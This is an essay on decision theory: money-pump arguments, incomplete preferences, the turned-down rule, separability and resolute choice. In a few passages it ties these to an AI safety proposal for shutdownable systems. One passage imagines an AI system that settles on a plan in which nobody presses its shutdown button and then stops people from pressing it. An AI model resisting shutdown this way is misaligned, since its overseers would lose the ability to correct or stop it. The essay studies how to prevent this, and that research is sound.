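Sami Petersen combines the backward-looking and forward-looking halves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, motivated by a dispute in AI safety. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build an AI system that lets people shut it down. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell objected that such gaps would lead a system to follow plans it ranks below other available plans. If they were right, a capable system would be under pressure to remove the feature that kept it safe.

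Petersen distinguishes two properties we might want in such an agent. It is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, meaning that its preferences never require it to take a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also resists non-forcing pumps, so that it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. Being unexploitable is easy. An agent qualifies if its preferences contain no circle with a strict preference in it, even if it considers only one offer at a time, because any pump that runs through a gap is non-forcing. The coin-tosser who loses a dollar every four offers is therefore unexploitable, so a rule for gaps has to aim at opportunism to be of much use.

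His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing from a menu that he takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first removes every option that it likes less than another on the menu. It then removes any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and one it has already removed. Suppose it prefers A to C, is indifferent between C and D, and can't rank A and D. The first step removes C and the second removes D. The egg and the album involve no indifference, so only the first step matters there.

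Dynamic Strong Maximality applies Strong Maximality to whole plans. At each choice, the agent keeps the plans still open to it that Strong Maximality permits. Among these, it avoids any plan that is strictly worse than one available earlier. This last step only selects among plans that are already acceptable, so it never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

In the single-souring pump, the agent begins with three plans, which end with A (the egg), B (the album) and A−. It rules out the plan ending with A− because it prefers A, so it may keep the egg or take the album. If it takes the album, Strong Maximality alone would permit it either to keep the album or to trade it for A−, since it can't rank the two. But A− is worse than the egg it could have kept, so the agent keeps the album.

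In the single-sweetening case, the plans end with A (the egg), B (the album) or A+ (the egg plus a dollar). The plan ending with A is now ruled out, because A+ is better. The agent must therefore accept the album at the first offer, even though it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. At the second offer it can keep the album or take A+. Either choice avoids the plain egg, the only outcome it would have reason to regret.

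The table shows where an agent can end up in each of the three series under each policy. The agent always starts with the egg, and only the last column assumes it knows the offers in advance.

| Series of offers | Coin toss | Status-quo rule | Turned-down rule, one offer at a time | Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A, B or A− | A | A or B | A or B |
| Dual-souring | A, B, A− or B− | A | A or B | A or B |
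| Single-sweetening | A, B or A+ | A | A, B or A+ | B or A+ |

Foresight does not change the outcomes in the first two rows. An agent that only wants to avoid paying for what it could have had for free can do so by looking back at its earlier choices. It needs to look ahead only to collect gains that are available only after a swap it is undecided about.

Wentworth replies to such solutions that agents in the real world rarely know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees make the problem look easier than it is. The objection is reasonable, but an agent can plan with probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the second trader will turn up, and that it would accept A+ if he did. Taking the album is then a gamble with equal chances of A+ and B. If the agent prefers that gamble to the egg, it should swap. If it can't rank the two, it can choose either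 without giving up a sure gain.

Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality keeps an agent opportunistic under this sort of uncertainty. If the agent picks an acceptable plan afresh at each point, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from the end. Strong Maximality without the condition about the past does not guarantee the same result for an agent that reasons backwards.

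Petersen can't protect an agent from offers it never considered. If it doesn't know that A+ exists, it may keep the egg and later discover that it could have done better. But an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between the egg and the album would also choose arbitrarily at the first offer, and might also regret it. Petersen attributes the loss to the agent's ignorance, and it's hard to see how completing the agent's preferences would have helped.

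### A pump meant to force the loss

All this assumes an agent that cannot rank some of its options can always avoid being exploited. Gustafsson disputes this with his Precaution Money Pump, which is supposed to force such an agent to pay even when it knows every offer in advance.

The agent again has the egg. The trader makes up to four offers, each in exchange for the egg, and stops as soon as the agent accepts one. He first offers A−, the egg minus a dollar, then A−−, the egg minus two dollars, then the album, and finally B−, the album minus a dollar. The agent can't rank the egg against B−, or A−− against the album. Gustafsson reasons backwards, so the table starts with the last offer.

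| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Gustafsson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B− | B− | A | The agent may do either |
| B | B | A or B− | It must accept |
| A−− | A−− | B | It may do either |
| A− | A− | A−− or B | It must accept |

The agent therefore accepts the trader's opening offer and pays one dollar for its own egg, because it would otherwise go on to pay two. Gustafsson adds that if small sums never decide the agent's choices, the trader can extend the series backwards until the opening offer is ruinous.

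Twice in this argument the agent "must" accept an offer, both times because of a principle of precaution. The agent shouldn't go on if doing so might lead to something worse than it can have now and can't lead to anything it prefers. When the trader offers the album, the agent takes it because refusing might lead to B−, which is worse than the album, and could otherwise lead only to the egg, which the agent doesn't prefer to the album.

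The obvious response is that the agent could refuse the album and then refuse B− as well. Nobody is going to make it accept. Gustafsson has an argument against this, which is easiest to follow in the single-souring pump:

1. Swapping the egg for the album and the album for A− is an irrational sequence of choices, because the agent could have kept the egg.
2. If a sequence is irrational and the agent's preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence must be irrational.
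3. Swapping the album for A− is not irrational. The agent can't rank the two, and by then it can no longer keep the egg.
4. So the irrational choice was swapping the egg for the album.
5. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent in fact does afterwards. So the first swap was irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album.

He supports this by arguing that an agent that ends with A− should regret giving up the egg, but has no reason to regret the second swap, in which it gave up an album that it didn't prefer to A−.

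The third step is false under the turned-down rule, which forbids an agent that gave up the egg from taking A−. Under this rule, the second swap is the mistake and the first was harmless. Gustafsson's step relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open affect what it is rational to choose now.

To block the Precaution Money Pump, it's enough to deny that the agent may accept B− after refusing the album. Refusing the album then leaves the agent with the egg for certain, and it may refuse because it can't rank the two. So if it refuses A−−, it will end with either the egg or the album. It prefers the egg to A−− and can't rank the album and A−−, so precaution requires it to refuse A−−. The same reasoning applies to A−, so under Gustafsson's own principle of precaution, an agent that won't take B− must keep its dollar.

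He considers an agent that is certain it would break later ties in favour of the harmless option, and asks why it should take precautions. He answers that the agent's certainty makes no difference, because none of the five steps refers to what it expects to do. He allows that his argument would fail if it were irrational for such an agent to break its own tie-breaking rule, because that irrationality would contradict separability. He and Thornley therefore agree that separability is where the argument can be resisted, but disagree about whether an agent may rationally do so.

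The pump also depends on Gustafsson's assumption that if the agent can't rank the egg and the album, and making the egg a little worse doesn't settle the choice, then making the album a little worse needn't settle it either. He reasons that the agent's perplexity is about the comparison, so it should persist after a small loss on either side. Without this assumption, the agent might strictly prefer the egg to the slightly worse album, B−. It would then refuse the last offer on its preferences alone, and the rest of the pump would fail in the same way. His reason seems plausible for eggs and albums, and the turned-down rule works whether or not it is right.

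An agent that follows the status-quo rule also avoids a loss over the four offers, and it doesn't have to remember any of them. It refuses two because they are worse than the egg and the other two because it can't rank them against the egg.

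## How the order of offers decides the outcome

Two traders can offer an agent the same contracts at the same prices, but in a different order, and leave it with different contracts. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, starts with A, follows the no-worse-return rule, and considers each offer as it comes. Every swap costs $20. One trader offers C and then B. The agent prefers C to A and B to C, so it accepts both offers and ends with B, having paid $40. The other offers B and then C. The agent refuses B because it prefers A, then accepts C and ends with it, having paid $20.

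The second trader could now offer B again. The no-worse-return rule covers only what the agent has held, and the agent has never held B, so it accepts and ends up where the first trader would have left it. If the rule also covered offers the agent had refused, the agent would have to keep C. It would save $20 and have a contract it prefers to A, instead of one it likes less.

Applying the rule to refusals has a drawback. Suppose a rival wants the associate post (B) for himself. He can offer B to the agent while it still holds A, knowing the agent will refuse. The rule then stops the agent from ever buying B at that price or a higher one, and the rival loses nothing by making the offer.

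Knowing both offers in advance changes where the agent ends up, but the order still matters.

| Order of offers | Agent considers one offer at a time | Agent knows both offers in advance |
|---|---|---|
| C, then B | B, after two fees | A, after no fees |
| B, then C | C, after one fee | B, after one fee |

An agent that expects to be offered B after C refuses C, because accepting it would lead to B and the agent would rather keep A. But if B is offered first, as in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent accepts it because refusing would lead to C. A trader who knows which kind of agent he is dealing with can therefore always leave it with B, the option it ranks directly below the one it started with.

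The chair of a committee can have the same power. If the committee's majority preferences run in a circle (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) and it votes on two options at a time, dropping the loser, the option that enters last always wins. If Z enters last, for example, X beats Y and then Z beats X. The chair can get any of the three by choosing which enters last, without changing anybody's vote.

### Longer circles

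Suppose the options are numbered from 1 to n, and the agent prefers each option to the next, and option n to option 1. It has no preference between any other pair, and swaps only for something it strictly prefers. It starts with option 1. If the trader offers n, then n − 1, and so on down to 2, the agent accepts every offer. After n − 1 swaps, the most the rule allows, it ends with option 2, even though it prefers option 1.

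The trader can also make the agent stop at any other option, k. He first offers options 2 to k − 1, which the agent refuses because it still holds option 1. Then he offers n, n − 1 and so on down to k. If he has to offer every option once, he can't let the agent keep option 1, because it will accept option n whenever he offers it.

The danger comes almost entirely from someone choosing the order. Suppose the offers come in random order, once each. The agent makes at least two swaps only if n comes before n − 1, which has a chance of 1/2. It makes at least three only if n, n − 1 and n − 2 come in that order, which has a chance of 1/6. The chance of at least m swaps is 1/m!, so the average number of swaps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 and so on, which stays below 1.72 however long the circle is. With a hundred options and a $20 fee, the agent loses about $34 on average, compared with $1,980 if the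 trader picks the order.

If the agent is offered the whole list repeatedly, it eventually reaches option 2 even when the order is random, because it can make at least one more swap in each round. An agent that also counts refusals keeps whatever option it happens to hold at the end of the first round, because by then it has held or refused every option.

### Exceptions to the rule

When the college abolishes its assistant posts, Mr. S. needs an exception to the no-worse-return rule to buy back his full professorship. But a trader can exploit exceptions to the rule.

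If Mr. S. let the ban on each contract expire after a year, the trader could wait and then resume trading. On the first day, the trader moves Mr. S. from A to C and then from C to B, for $40 in total. A year later, the bans on A and C have lapsed, so the trader sells him A and then C for another $40. He has to stop there because Mr. S. has only just given up B. The limit of n − 1 swaps now applies to each year, so the total loss has no limit. With a longer ban, Mr. S. loses less money but has to wait longer when he has a good reason to return to a contract. If the ban instead expired after a certain number of offers, the trader wouldn't have to wait, since he could reach that number by making offers he knew Mr. S. would refuse.

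A fixed allowance of returns is safer. Each swap takes the agent either to a kind of option it has never held or back to one it has, so with n kinds of option, an agent that allows itself k returns can make at most n − 1 + k swaps. With three contracts and two returns, Mr. S. can lose at most $80. But the trader will get Mr. S. to use both returns on the first day, so he will have none left when the college announces its plans.

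The most natural exception lets the agent reopen a contract when new facts come in. It can't cover every new fact, because the trader could then get around the rule with irrelevant news, such as that he had repainted the office. Davidson and colleagues were willing to excuse Mr. S. if he had changed his mind about two of the posts, which suggests a stricter test: the agent may return to an option only if the news reverses the preference that made it give up that option. Mr. S. gave up A because he preferred C. If the college abolishes the assistant posts, he will prefer A to C, so he may return to A.

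This test also makes it harder to restart the pump. If Mr. S. now prefers A to C, and still prefers A to B and B to C, his preferences no longer form a cycle. Reversing any one of the three original preferences would have had the same effect.

The dean can still make money if he controls whether the assistant post is kept. He sells Mr. S. the assistant post, announces its abolition, sells him back the full professorship, and then cancels the abolition. Mr. S. now prefers the assistant post again, and the test lets him buy it again. The dean collects $40 each time he repeats this cycle, without lying. However, someone with perfectly consistent preferences, who wants the assistant post if it will last and the full professorship if it won't, would lose just as much. Mr. S. could protect himself by ignoring news that the seller can create or undo, but he would then have to ignore the dean's announcement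 even when it was final.

### What the agent looks like from outside

The order of offers also affects an agent with preferential gaps, even though its preferences don't form a circle. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg, who can't rank the egg against the wedding album unless their prices differ by more than $50, swaps the egg for the album and later swaps back, both times for free. It has now turned down both items, so the turned-down rule forbids it to pay a dollar to swap one for the other, although it may keep swapping them for free. An observer would conclude that it was indifferent between them.

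A bonus could distinguish this agent from an indifferent one. If the trader offers the album plus a dollar for the egg, an indifferent agent will accept, but this one may refuse. If it does, the rule forbids it to accept the plain album later, because it has already turned down the album plus a dollar. From then on it acts as if the album were worth a dollar less than the egg. Each time it refuses a higher bonus, this difference grows, until the bonus exceeds $50 and the agent strictly prefers the album with the bonus.

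Critics of Thornley's rule have therefore called it "coherence with extra steps". They argue that an agent with preferential gaps and a memory ends up acting on a utility function that depends on which offers it happened to receive early on. Its designer could have supplied a utility function at the start, and the agent would not have needed the memory.

Their case is stronger than it may seem, because the exchange rate can even pass the payment test for a strict preference. Suppose the agent has made only the first swap, from egg to album. A court is about to order the agent to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, but the agent can prevent the order by paying a dollar. It will end up with either the album minus a dollar or the egg minus a dollar. The rule forbids the second outcome, because it is worse than the egg the agent turned down, so the agent pays. An agent with the same gaps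 that had never owned or refused the egg could have either paid or accepted the trade.

Still, the agent doesn't have to rank all the options. Suppose it can choose between the album, the egg, and the egg plus a dollar, and takes the album. The next day it can choose between the album, the album plus a dollar, and the egg plus a dollar, and takes the egg plus a dollar. The turned-down rule permits both choices, but no ranking fits them. The first choice puts the album at least level with the egg plus a dollar, so the agent should have taken the album plus a dollar the next day. An observer who sees only what the agent holds at the end of a single run can't detect this inconsistency, because whatever the agent ends with could have been its favourite.

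### Whether the agent would do better without its gaps

An agent may deliberately close gaps in its preferences if they leave it worse off. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth described an agent that, given pepperoni or mushroom pizza, prefers whichever it already has, and he thought this gap in its preferences did it no harm. The alignment researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such an agent can do better by its own standards if it commits itself to more complete preferences.

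Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. They give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The order of offers matters here as well. Suppose John and David start with cheese. If they are offered mushroom, then anchovy, then pepperoni, they accept mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and they accept pepperoni. If anchovy comes first, they accept it, and David then vetoes everything except sausage.

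John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either. *Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences strongly incomplete when an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. No utility function fits such preferences. The remedy is a contract in which John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

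In a small version, suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and get one offer. The offer is pepperoni with probability 3/4. Otherwise, it is whichever of mushroom and anchovy they don't have.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 2/8 | 6/8 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
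| John gives up his veto, David gives up his with a chance of 1/3 | 0 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 2.5 | 2 |

David wouldn't sign the simple contract because pepperoni comes up so often that he would lose more anchovy than he gained. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have the two committee members draw lots when they sign. With the right odds, the committee gets anchovy as often as before but sometimes gets pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can repeat this as long as its preferences are strongly incomplete. Once its preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, the options fall into groups that the agent can rank, and a utility function can represent its preferences.

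Wentworth's interest began with financial markets. Traders who each have a utility function can form a market that has no utility function, because the result of trading depends on the path the trades took. If the argument is right, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

*Why Not Subagents?* lists several limits to the argument. Two members who expect different offers may not find a probability that suits them both. The members also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they veto swaps, which fits a designer setting a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance better than an agent deciding for itself. If they thought ahead during trading too, they might want mushroom pizza just to trade it to a vegetarian for sausage. The mushroom pizza would then be worth less to them as the time left to trade it ran out, so they would need to agree on a policy instead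 of a fixed ranking. Drawing up such contracts could also take more resources than the contracts bring in.

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, not the gaps. In the small version, an agent could plan before it knew which pizza it would start with. It would rule out the plan in the first row, because the plan in the last row is better for both members. It would then get the whole gain while keeping its gaps, so a contract would add nothing.

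He showed that closing a gap in its preferences doesn't always help an agent that can't plan. Suppose the agent must pick the egg or the album. There is an even chance that picking the album would let it trade up to the egg plus a dollar, and otherwise picking the egg would let it trade up to the album plus a dollar. If it picks the egg with probability p, its chance of missing the better deal is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to one of them doesn't help. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, always picking the album reduces the risk to 0.4, but foresight would remove it.

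Thornley concedes a different weakness. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, because without it the agent might choose Y. It has no such reason to keep a gap. If it came to prefer the album to the egg, it would choose the album, and it has no objection to that now. So its gaps may disappear even if the agent gains nothing by closing them.

### How far the drift can go

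Petersen calls the drift towards complete preferences "trammelling". His reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* begins with Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require and the choices the agent actually makes. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. If the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But we can't conclude that it preferred the hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

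He applies this to agents that follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, his rule against choosing a plan worse than one that was available earlier. If the agent knows what offers may come, its plan covers them, and any plan that was acceptable at the start remains acceptable later. The agent will reliably keep the album when the trader offers the egg minus a dollar, but only because it could have had the egg without paying the dollar. It was choosing among the album, the egg, and the egg minus a dollar, and it still compares the album with the egg as it did before.

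Offers the agent never considered are harder to deal with. Suppose it swaps the egg for the album and thinks trading is over, and the trader then unexpectedly offers the egg minus a dollar. Under a version of Petersen's rule for such surprises, the agent may not accept anything worse than what it knew it could have had, so it has to keep the album. Petersen accepts that some trammelling occurs here. It doesn't occur if the surprise only adds choices among options the agent already knew about.

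He also proves a limit for options that fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises come, the agent remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, suppose there are ten keepsakes, each available at ten prices, and the agent can't compare different keepsakes whatever they cost. The hundred options then form ten classes. The agent may learn to refuse the more expensive versions, but it will never have to favour one keepsake over another at their lowest prices.

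The proof assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The egg's owner doesn't meet this condition, because it can compare the egg with the album minus $60, and the album minus $60 with the album, but not the egg with the album. Petersen's guarantee therefore doesn't cover gaps that a large enough sum would close, which probably include most of the gaps people have. It does suit Thornley's shutdown proposal, in which the AI system can't compare any two outcomes where it shuts down at different times.

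Wentworth objected in a comment that this reply changes the subject. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan when switched on and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the start. He imagined a system that can't rank having its shutdown button pressed against not having it pressed. If it picks a plan in which nobody presses the button, it may then stop people from pressing the button, and the fact that it could have picked another plan does little to help.

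Petersen agreed that permitting both outcomes isn't enough to make a system safe, and said that Thornley's proposal has further requirements for that. The gap is meant to ensure that the system doesn't mind whether one outcome becomes more likely than the other. They came close to agreeing on a test of whether the system would ever spend resources to get the button pressed or to prevent that. Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with Thornley's other requirements, so he couldn't say for certain that a system following both would pass, and the theorems on trammelling don't settle the question.

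### Utilities over whole histories

Whether a utility function fits these agents depends on what we assign utilities to. Suppose an agent cares only about what it holds when trading ends, and nothing is uncertain. If it chooses X over Y at one time, and Y over X when it faces the same choice after a different history, both choices can be optimal only if the final holdings that X and Y lead to have the same utility. If enough of these reversals link all the possible final holdings, they must all have the same utility. Every way of behaving would then be optimal, so the utility function couldn't predict what the agent will do. For example, an agent that never trades, whatever it holds, would have to value every option equally.

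The agent that counts refusals produces such a reversal. After offers of B and C, it holds C, has paid $20, and refuses to pay another $20 for B. If the trader had offered only C, the agent would have the same holdings but would accept B at that price. To fit both choices, a utility function over final holdings would have to assign the same value to C after one fee and B after two, but the agent strictly prefers B after two.

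The reversal disappears if we count the agent's record as part of its situation. Holding C after refusing B is then different from holding C without having refused B, and the agent never faces the same choice twice. We can then write down a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent has kept to its rule and 0 to every other, and we can do the same for any other behaviour.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can depend on an agent's whole history of situations and actions, and argues that preferences about actions make useful safety properties possible. A designer could still use such a utility function to build an agent that values following the no-worse-return rule.

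But we could use the function to predict the agent's choices only if we knew what it had already held and refused. Two copies of the agent that receive the same offers in a different order may respond differently to the next offer.

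## Whether it is rational to let past choices count

A decision tree is a diagram of every choice an agent could face, with a branch for each option and each chance outcome. According to decision-tree separability, what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the branches the agent can still reach. Options it gave up earlier don't count, and neither do prizes it might have won in a draw that is now over. Separability therefore implies that if two agents have the same preferences, contract, money and future offers, the same choices are rational for both, even if only one of them used to own contract A.

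An agent can obey separability and still use its memory. It may expect a dean who cheated it last year to cheat again, because that affects what it will get. It may also care about the past directly, like the person in Broome's example who doesn't want to stay at home out of cowardice. Separability only forbids the agent to choose differently in two situations that are alike, from now on, in everything it cares about. The no-worse-return rule breaks separability because an agent that holds B must refuse A− if it once held A, but may accept A− if it didn't.

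Every forcing money pump relies on separability. The agent could keep A by refusing every offer, and a single offer can't force it to pay, because it prefers A to A−. The trader therefore needs later offers, and the argument has to show that the agent would rationally accept one of them. In the Upfront Money Pump, the argument depends on the last offer, where the agent would take C because it prefers C to A and nothing else counts. If an earlier decision to keep A could be a good reason to refuse C, the agent could refuse all three offers.

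*Money-Pump Arguments* lists separability among the assumptions of its pumps against circular preferences, preferential gaps, intransitive preferences and violations of Independence (the condition that adding the same third possibility to two lotteries shouldn't change which one an agent prefers). The argument for Continuity doesn't list it, because the agent makes only one choice, but that argument assumes the results of the others. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) presents a pump against people who avoid or seek bets with unknown odds. Like the Upfront Money Pump, it works without assuming that a rational agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice. But its agents still give up something they could have kept for free, so they too could escape if it were rational to decide to keep it and then stick to that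 decision.

### The case for ignoring the past

Gustafsson's main reason for accepting separability is that an option the agent has passed up is a sunk cost. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg has swapped it for the wedding album and can now have the egg back for a dollar. The owner could have kept the egg for free this morning, but that option is gone now, whatever the owner decides about the offer.

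One way to resist is forward induction, reasoning on the assumption that one's own earlier choices were rational. If giving up the egg was rational, the agent must now keep the album, because paying to get the egg back would make the two swaps together a waste of a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't explain why the agent should care, at the second swap, whether the first was rational. He seems right, since making an earlier choice look sensible isn't worth anything in itself. But an agent can still follow the turned-down rule because agents who follow it keep their money.

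Another objection is that only the series of swaps is irrational, not either swap alone. Gustafsson answers that nobody chooses a whole series at once. If the agent did nothing wrong at any moment, it could never have learned from a requirement on the series when to stop. And if the requirement rules out the last swap, then that swap is irrational. Thornley's rule fits this second possibility.

### Resolute choice and Gustafsson's objections

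A resolute agent sticks to a plan it has adopted, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the Upfront Money Pump, it could plan to refuse all three offers, and so keep A and pay nothing. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this could work and rejects them all.

On the simplest account, which *Money-Pump Arguments* attributes to David Gauthier and Lara Buchak, the agent acts against its preference. When offered C, it prefers C to A but keeps A because it planned to. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so if it still prefers C after taking everything into account, it has no reason left to keep A. One might reply that without the plan, the agent would have paid for A−. Gustafsson thinks this may be a good reason to adopt the plan but not to carry it out, because by the time the trader offers C, the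 alternative to keeping A is C, which the agent prefers.

The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, and come to prefer A to both B and C. Gustafsson associates this account with Edward McClennen, who did most to develop resolute choice. The agent then has no temptation to resist, but Gustafsson counts this as a victory for the money-pump argument, because if an agent has to give up its circular preferences to be safe, something was wrong with them. He says much the same about the finding that real people don't let anyone pump them for long. In his view, people who revise their preferences after a few losses have learned what the argument was meant to show.

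He also objects that changing one's preferences is something extra the agent can do at the start, so it should have its own branch in the decision tree. If we attach a high enough cost to that branch, the agent won't change its preferences, and it faces the original pump again.

Someone with preferential gaps might say they are not revising anything, because they form a view only when a choice comes up. Gustafsson replies that an agent that hasn't yet compared two options doesn't have a gap between them. It has a gap only if it would still fail to rank them after the comparison.

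A plan would also work if it made deviating impossible, but someone who has only decided to refuse C can still take it. Homer's Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because deciding to sail past the Sirens wasn't enough. If the agent does have a rope, using it is again an extra branch in the decision tree, and we can stipulate that the rope is expensive.

Two further accounts have the agent care about being steadfast. On the first, it has a second-order preference, a preference about which of its preferences to act on. Gustafsson thinks that any such preference belongs in the agent's overall preferences, and that we should describe the outcomes in more detail instead. This gives the second account, on which the agent prefers "A, as planned" to "C, after breaking the plan". He considers this preference irrational, because the agent already preferred C to A when it made the plan, and having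 made a decision doesn't by itself give it a reason to carry the decision out.

The agent might care about not being pumped rather than about its plan. When the trader offers A− for B, the free A is gone, so Gustafsson again calls the loss a sunk cost. The Upfront Money Pump needs a longer answer, because the agent still holds A when the trader asks for money. Gustafsson points out that after refusing A−, the agent can no longer be pumped, so a dislike of being pumped wouldn't stop it from accepting B. The agent can foresee this, so it should regard A as already lost. On his view, it is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free, but not necessarily for something you can no longer have for free. If the agent cares about the plan itself, this answer doesn't work, and he has only the claim that past decisions provide no reasons.

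On the mildest account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This can't help against the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent prefers to abandon its plan. It could help against the Precaution Money Pump. There the agent has refused the album and must choose between its egg and B−, the album minus a dollar. If it planned to keep the egg, it keeps it. Gustafsson doesn't object to an agent keeping the egg, but he sees nothing irrational in taking B− instead. The agent never preferred the plan of keeping the egg to the plan that ends with B−. It had ruled out B− only because it could get the album without paying the dollar, and now it can't. Taking B− would make the earlier refusal of the album look irrational, but in his view the fault is in the refusal.

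### Why an agent might stick to its plan

McClennen's defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is practical. Suppose two agents with the same circular preferences meet the trader from the Upfront Money Pump. One obeys separability and ends with A−, while the other resolves to keep A and does so. If practical rationality is about serving one's own preferences, it's strange to call only the first agent rational, since both agents prefer A to A−. The first agent would even have paid a small enough fee to be bound to keep A, as Odysseus was bound to the mast, while the resolute agent keeps A without paying.

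This is awkward for anyone who uses money pumps, because they also argue from losses. The agent loses money because it has circular preferences and obeys separability. Giving up either would prevent the loss, so we can't tell from the loss alone which one to give up. Gustafsson needs an independent reason to keep separability, and the sunk-cost argument is meant to provide it. How far the pumps succeed therefore depends on how convincing we find that argument.

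McClennen's defence is a better fit for a plan to keep A than for the no-worse-return rule. Against this trader, the rule can leave an agent with B, which it likes less than A−, so we can't say the agent did better by its own preferences.

Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He suggests that the rationality of actions is local, so that we judge each action where it occurs and not as part of a series. That would count against McClennen, but it would also weaken the money-pump argument. Exploitation happens over a series of actions, so a trader could exploit an agent that had not acted irrationally at any point.

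A more radical reply rejects Gustafsson's assumption that an agent's preferences between options are the final standard for judging its choices. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that we should judge choices by more basic desires, such as Mr. S.'s desires for money and prestige. Those desires may not settle how he should rank three jobs that each offer some of both. So he might serve them perfectly well by keeping his cyclic preferences most of the time, but acting against one of them at a crucial moment or changing it temporarily. Thoma concludes that the money-pump argument can require acyclic preferences only of agents who want their choice dispositions to remain stable across times and contexts. An agent that follows the no-worse-return rule gives up some of that stability, since it will trade B for A− on one occasion and refuse on another.

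The definition of a preference also matters. For Gustafsson it is a disposition to rank two options in one's mind when comparing them, so an agent can have a preference and act against it. Economists often define preferences by choices instead, so an agent can't choose against a preference, although its choices may look intransitive over time. Mandler (2025) argues that agents can violate the standard axioms without harm on either kind of definition, because the status-quo rule protects them. Preferences may be incomplete if they are judgements about welfare, and a series of them may be intransitive if they are choices.

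### Looking back before the next trade

In his 1986 paper on money pumps, Schick pointed out that the trader relies on Mr. S. to value each swap as though he had made no others, and saw no reason why he should. Mr. S. might pay $20 for each of the three swaps if he considered them separately, but nobody would pay $60 for all three together, because they end where they began. Before he agrees to the third swap, Mr. S. can look back, see that it would return him to his original option, and decide that it isn't worth $20 to him in the circumstances.

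The sunk-cost objection applies here too, though perhaps less directly than it seems. Mr. S. is asking what the third swap is worth to someone who has made the other two, not trying to recover the $40 he has already spent. Gustafsson would answer that Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate post whatever he did before, and that if he doesn't, his preferences are not the circular ones we started with. That is a fair description of what has happened, but it doesn't show that Mr. S. was wrong to take his earlier swaps into account. The dispute is now about whether he may rationally care how he came to hold a contract.

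Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which it seems reasonable to let past choices count. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat. She answers that he has had his chance. If she considered only her remaining options, she would have to toss again after every result, and nobody would ever get the treat.

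Machina argues that a risk an agent has already borne can still affect what it wants next, as a meal it has already eaten can. This matters for agents whose attitudes to risk don't fit expected-utility theory. Suppose an agent would rather have $1 million for certain than a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but would rather have a 10 per cent chance of $5 million than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. It holds a ticket with an 89 per cent chance of paying nothing and an 11 per cent chance of leading to the 10-in-11 gamble, so its overall chance of winning $5 million is 10 per cent.

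A trader asks for a small fee to go away. If the agent refuses and its ticket survives the draw, the trader will offer $1 million in exchange for the gamble. An agent that obeys separability knows it would accept, so refusing to pay would leave it with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. It prefers its present ticket minus the fee, so it pays to keep a ticket it already owns. Machina's agent pays nothing because it would turn down the $1 million. After surviving the draw, it would still count the 89 per cent risk as part of what it chose.

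The mother's case is easier to accept than this one, but a defender of separability can accommodate it. If "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat without one", and it is rational to care about fairness, then the mother isn't ignoring separability. This defence is harder to make for the ticket. An agent that has survived the draw has the same prospects as one that was simply given the gamble, and it isn't obvious what the first could reasonably care about that would make it turn down a million dollars when the second would take it. Machina answers that the first has run a risk that the second has not, and people will differ over whether that is enough. Mr. S. has a weaker case still, because he hasn't run any risks and would have to say that a contract he once held matters in the way the mother's toss does.

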